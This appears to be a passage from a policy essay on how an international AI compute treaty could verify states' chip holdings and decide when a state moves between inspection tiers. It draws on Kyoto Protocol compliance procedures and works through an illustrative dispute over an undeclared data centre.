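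The treaty body can establish that a state missed a deadline without estimating anything, and the state can hardly dispute it. Mauritania sent its overdue ozone data within days of a recommendation to move it to the class with heavier duties. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could also define a refusal to cooperate with verification as a breach in itself, and presume that it indicates a more serious violation. But neither rule would catch a government that files a false declaration on time and answers every inquiry. An automatic move to the upper tier would also be a clearly disproportionate response to a late form from a small island with no data centres.

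The remaining option is to let governments vote on each case. They can deal with situations the drafters did not foresee, as they did when they restored Syria's rights after its government fell. But states can lobby their allies, and the states with the most chips would probably have the most influence over the vote. Governments could instead vote only on general rules, such as the level of the boundary, and leave individual cases to others. Kyoto's conference largely worked this way, giving the Compliance Committee general policy guidance and hearing only limited appeals.

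### Who should make the finding

AI governance researchers have described several possible reviewers without settling on one. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, distinguish direct checks, by another state or an international body, from indirect ones, in which a national regulator checks its own companies and outsiders check the regulator. States could also send groups of experts to inspect one another, as members already do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Harack and colleagues expect states to prefer direct checks when inspecting others, because the information is more reliable, and indirect checks when being inspected, because they can then protect their secrets. The paper takes no position on which is better, or on whether the treaty needs an international institution.

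Scholefield and colleagues propose, more specifically, an international network of AI safety institutes with the authority to pause development if the risks are unacceptable. These institutes are mostly government bodies that test advanced models. They have technical staff, but a national institute would have a conflict of interest if its own government's tier were at stake. The network could adopt Kyoto's rule that nobody reviews their own country, but an American institute might still find it hard to persuade China that it was neutral, and vice versa.

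Tiers based on holdings would at least make reviews less intrusive. Baker and colleagues point out that reviewers can check a limit on ownership without looking at what the chips do.

For the most sensitive sites, drafters could borrow another idea from Harack and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with checking software. Human assessors would examine secret material inside a secure facility that both sides monitor, and would send out only a yes or a no. This could suit a military data centre, because the treaty body may need to know only whether the site takes the state over 100,000. However, repeated answers would gradually reveal more, and the assessors might have to accept restrictions on their later employment.

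The Kyoto Protocol's experience suggests keeping reviewers separate from the people who help states. Huggins (2015), in *The Desirability of Depoliticization*, describes the protocol as remarkable for trying to take politics out of compliance decisions, but finds that it only partly succeeded. The protocol had a facilitative branch to advise countries and an enforcement branch that could suspend their rights. Governments and reviewers bypassed the facilitative branch, and the reviewers, who were small teams of technical experts, took over much of its work. Huggins argues that their improvised diplomacy raised doubts about whether they treated countries consistently, and proposes limiting them to technical and procedural tasks.

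A reviewer who has spent a month helping a ministry build its chip register may be reluctant to report that the register is wrong, but will also know where it is weak. A compute treaty could let those who help build a register pass their records to a separate review team, so that this knowledge isn't lost.

The people who adopt a finding also need to be independent. The rules consolidated by the UNFCCC (2022) require members of Kyoto's Compliance Committee to swear to act impartially and to disclose conflicts of interest. The committee nevertheless decided that sitting on a national delegation at climate talks is not in itself a conflict for a member, although the UNFCCC adds that it could become one in some circumstances. That seems too lenient for compute. A person who negotiates chip sales for one government should not also rule on the tier of a customer or a rival, and employees of chipmakers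 and cloud companies should be ineligible too.

### How sure reviewers should be

According to Harack and colleagues, no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable, so governments have to choose how much uncertainty to accept. In their example, a perfect monitoring system covers only 80% of a state's hardware, and whether the other 20% matters depends on the agreement's political purpose. In an agreement with tiers, that 20% may matter a great deal. If reviewers have verified 80,000 H100-equivalents and believe this is 80% of the total, the state is exactly at a boundary of 100,000.

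The right standard of proof depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If reviewers wrongly leave a state in the lower tier, a dangerous training run may go uninspected. If they wrongly move it up, it has to accept inspectors it should not have had. To keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible, the treaty body should place a state in the upper tier when

chance that it is over the boundary > W ÷ (W + M)

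where W is the cost of wrongly placing a state in the upper tier and M is the cost of missing one that belongs there. If missing a state is four times as costly, the right-hand side is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. Reviewers could then move a state up on a one-in-five chance that it was over the boundary, while a state that wanted to move down would have to convince them with 80% confidence that it was under.

Few governments would accept inspectors on a suspicion that has only a one-in-five chance of being right. They could also object that the formula understates the harm to them, because a wrongful inspection can't be completely undone. Harack and colleagues point out that a human assessor's memory can't be wiped the way a computer's can.

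A treaty might instead require reviewers to show that a state is more likely than not to be over the boundary before it moves up a tier, and still require 80% confidence that it is under the boundary before it moves down. If the evidence fell between these two standards, the state would stay where it was. Some states that the formula would move up would then remain in the lower tier, but the change might persuade more states to join.

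### Help before an adjustment

A cautious adjustment protects the treaty because a state can't lower its total by losing records. But it also treats two states with the same number of chips differently if one has better records. Suppose each holds 90,000 H100-equivalents. The first has complete company records, so reviewers know its total to within 2%, and their most cautious estimate is 91,800. The second has only customs values and an old survey, so the uncertainty is 15% and the most cautious estimate is 103,500. The second state moves to the upper tier because its records are worse.

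This would be a poor way to treat a country whose officials have never had the power or staff to collect the figures. The treaty could instead offer help, set a deadline, and apply the adjustment only if the state still had no adequate figure by then.

Inspectors on loan from the treaty body could do the counting quickly. If each site took the 11 inspector-days that chemical inspectors average, four sites without records would take 44 inspector-days. Four inspectors could finish in 11 days, so a 90-day limit would normally leave plenty of time.

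The offer would also help reviewers tell whether a government is unable or unwilling to count. A government that turns down a free count can no longer blame a lack of staff. It might still have an honest reason, such as having no legal right to enter private data centres. The treaty could allow one extension for changing the law, provided that in the meantime the government let inspectors into any sites it controlled.

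The limit must eventually expire. Under the Montreal Protocol, some countries temporarily placed in the lighter class stayed there long after their reports were due. A compute treaty could avoid this by having the adjustment take effect on a fixed date unless an independent panel, rather than a conference of governments, granted an extension.

### An invented case

A state declares 88,000 H100-equivalents, well below a boundary of 100,000. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) Reviewers then find a data centre that the government left out. They have no chip count for it, but grid records suggest that it draws between 15 and 20 megawatts. They estimate its size with a simple formula:

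number of chips = power drawn by the site ÷ power used per chip

At 1.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including cooling, 15 megawatts would support about 10,700 chips and 20 megawatts about 14,300. That puts the state's total between about 98,700 and 102,300, so the evidence fits either tier.

| Rule for choosing within the range | Result | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Use the lowest estimate | 98,700 | Lower |
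| Move up only if 90% sure | 64% chance of being over | Lower |
| Move up if more likely than not | 64% chance of being over | Upper |
| Use the midpoint | 100,500 | Upper |
| Use the highest estimate, as a cautious adjustment | 102,300 | Upper |

The 64% comes from assuming that every level of power between 15 and 20 megawatts is equally likely. The state crosses the boundary if the site has 12,000 chips, which use 16.8 megawatts. The range above that level covers 3.2 of the 5 megawatts, or 64%.

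The 1.4-kilowatt figure matters as much as the rule. Epoch AI's data for OpenAI imply about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. At that rate the site would hold between 13,500 and 18,000 H100-equivalents, and even the lowest estimate would put the state over 100,000. If the site also runs ordinary servers, the true number could be lower than any of these estimates. The treaty should therefore fix the power figures for each type of chip before anyone knows which state they will affect.

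The cautious adjustment adds 14,300 chips to a declaration of 88,000, an increase of 16%. That is more than twice the 7% at which a single year's report failed under Kyoto, and even the lowest estimate would add 12%. Reviewers can therefore conclude that the declaration was unreliable before they know which tier the state belongs in. The treaty could provide for an immediate response to the poor reporting, such as an audit of every large site, with the tier decided separately.

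### Comment and correction

The reviewers send their finding to the government, which replies that the site belongs to a foreign cloud company. Officials thought the company's home state would declare it. Under the treaty, chips count where they are located, so the explanation may excuse the officials but does not change the total.

Next, the reviewers ask for the company's stock list. If the list showed 11,200 H100-equivalents and a visit confirmed them, the state's total would be 99,200 and it would stay in the lower tier. If the list showed 13,000, the total would be 101,000 and the state would move up a tier. A government that had the list would want to produce it if it showed fewer than 12,000, because otherwise the state's total would be adjusted to 102,300. If a government could produce the list but doesn't, that is therefore some evidence that the true number is high. This inference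 doesn't apply to a government without access to the list, which is another reason to offer help first.

In this case the company refuses to share the list, and national law doesn't require it to. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to respond to ambiguous evidence, starting with a request for clarification. Reviewers could then investigate the suspicious site more closely than they would have time to do at every site. The investigation would probably resolve some of the doubt, and its cost and inconvenience would encourage governments to keep their records in order. The government here accepts an offer of inspectors, but the company turns them away at the gate. When the time limit expires, the reviewers adjust the total to 102,300.

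The government objects, so the dispute goes to an independent panel. Under Kyoto's timetable, 34 weeks could pass between the reviewers' list of problems and the panel's decision on an adjustment. If the state's holdings doubled every year, they would grow by 57% in that time. A shorter timetable might allow two weeks for an answer, one for a visit, two for comments and three for the decision. Holdings would still grow by about 11% in those eight weeks.

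The dispute would matter mostly for states whose holdings had stopped growing, and hardly at all for a state growing this fast. If its true total had been 88,000, it would have passed 100,000 about ten weeks after the date of the declaration. If the total had been 99,200, it would have done so in four days. The panel should therefore be able to ask for a current figure, because a ruling on an old one could be correct but no longer useful.

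### Duties during a dispute

If the state kept its lighter duties until the panel ruled, it would benefit from delay. If it took on the upper tier's duties at once, as developers do under the EU's AI Act while they contest a model's classification, it might have to show inspectors secrets that they turned out to have no right to see.

Drafters could limit the interim duties to the omitted site and to actions that are hard to reverse. The state would preserve the site's records, keep the chips where they are, and give notice before starting a large training run anywhere in the country. Its other data centres would keep their usual arrangements. These duties would stop the state from moving the evidence or completing a dangerous run during the dispute. They would place little burden on a state that turned out to be right. The company in this example could still refuse to cooperate, so the state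 would need a law to enforce the interim duties.

Baker and colleagues also consider a precautionary pause, in which the state switches off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. They reserve it for extreme cases because of its economic cost. At their assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an H100, switching off 14,300 chips for eight weeks would cost about $38 million. That would be out of proportion to a dispute about whether a state is 2% over a boundary, but it might be reasonable if reviewers had evidence that the hidden site was training a prohibited model. A pause also covers only the sites reviewers know about.

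### Appeal and reinstatement

The panel accepts the figure of 102,300, and the state moves up a tier, then appeals. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country had 45 days to appeal, and the enforcement branch's decision stood during the appeal, so a country could not postpone the consequences by appealing. If the conference of governments overrode a decision, it had to send the case back to the branch and could not substitute its own decision.

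Countries could appeal only over unfair procedure. According to the UNFCCC's *Procedural requirements and the scope and content of applicable law* (2011), a fair procedure included notice of the case, access to the information the branch used, a chance to comment, a hearing on request and written reasons for the decision. The UNFCCC says appeals were limited to protect the branch's independence and to stop countries from using them to obstruct its work.

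It was also unclear which decisions a country could appeal. An appeal had to concern a decision "relating to" the country's emissions limit. Read narrowly, this excluded every decision the branch had made by 2011, because the branch would not rule on the limits themselves until reviewers had finished checking the final year's emissions. On a broader reading, a country could also appeal against losing its trading rights, since the loss might make its limit harder to meet. Croatia appealed before the UNFCCC set out these two readings.

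A compute treaty should state exactly which decisions are open to appeal. It could safely allow appeals about facts as well as procedure, because a second team can recount the chips in a building, whereas nobody can now measure a country's emissions in 2008. If the state in the example asked for a recount and got the company to let the new team in, the team could probably replace the estimate with an actual count in days. The state would have to pay for the recount if it lost, to discourage it from asking for one every year.

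Suppose the state loses its appeal, but six months later its parliament passes a law forcing the company to hand over its records. The records show that the site held 11,200 H100-equivalents on the date of the declaration, and inspectors confirm that neither this site nor any other has grown since. The better figure could then replace the adjustment, as under Kyoto. A country that had lost its Kyoto trading rights could apply to regain them, either through a review team or directly to the enforcement branch. If the team reported that the problem was solved, the branch had to restore the rights unless it disagreed.

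The state should return to the lower tier as soon as reviewers confirm its total of 99,200, because it was never over the boundary. Its penalty for leaving out the site could remain, since the original declaration was still wrong. A state that was over the boundary and later sold some of its chips could reasonably have to meet a stricter test.

### Margins and successive reports

The simplest such test sets the threshold for moving down a tier below the threshold for moving up. Suppose a state reports holdings of 101,000, 98,000, 102,000 and 97,000 chips in four successive reports. With a single threshold at 100,000, it would change tier every time. If it moved up at 100,000 but moved down only below 90,000, it would move up once and stay there. Inspectors could then plan their visits, and a state could not escape its duties by switching off a few thousand chips before each report.

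The case for a margin for error is weaker when a state is moving up a tier. If states moved up only above 105,000, to allow for counting mistakes, a government that wanted the lighter duties could aim for 104,900. Such a margin would also work against cautious adjustments, because the same uncertainty would count once against the state and once in its favour. In the invented case, reviewers would raise the state's total to 102,300 because its records were poor, but the margin would still leave it in the lower tier.

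It would be better to use a margin to decide which states get an early review. If every declaration between 85,000 and 115,000 H100-equivalents led to a visit, the state that declared 88,000 would have had one, although inspectors would still have needed grid records or another lead to find the omitted site. Lying would also be harder, because a state with 104,000 would have to hide more than 19,000 to avoid a visit, instead of the little over 4,000 that would put it below the boundary.

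The treaty could also require two successive reports on the new side of the boundary before a state changed tier. If honest mistakes had a 10% chance of pushing a state's reported total over the boundary, and the mistakes in each report were independent, the chance of this happening twice in a row would be 1%. In practice the chance would be higher, because a ministry that uses the wrong conversion factor one year will probably use it again the next.

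Waiting for a second report is risky when a state is moving up a tier. If its holdings double every year and it reports annually, a state that first declares 100,000 will have 200,000 by the time it changes tier. With quarterly reports it would have about 119,000, which is more tolerable but still means three months without the upper tier's inspections. When a state is moving down, the delay burdens only the state, which has to accept inspectors for one more reporting period.

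It therefore seems sensible for a state to enter the upper tier after one report above 100,000 and to leave it after two successive reports below 90,000. A state could still try to cheat by shipping 15,000 chips to a neighbour for six months and then bringing them back. To prevent this, the treaty could count chips sent abroad towards the sender's total for a year unless the receiving state declared them.
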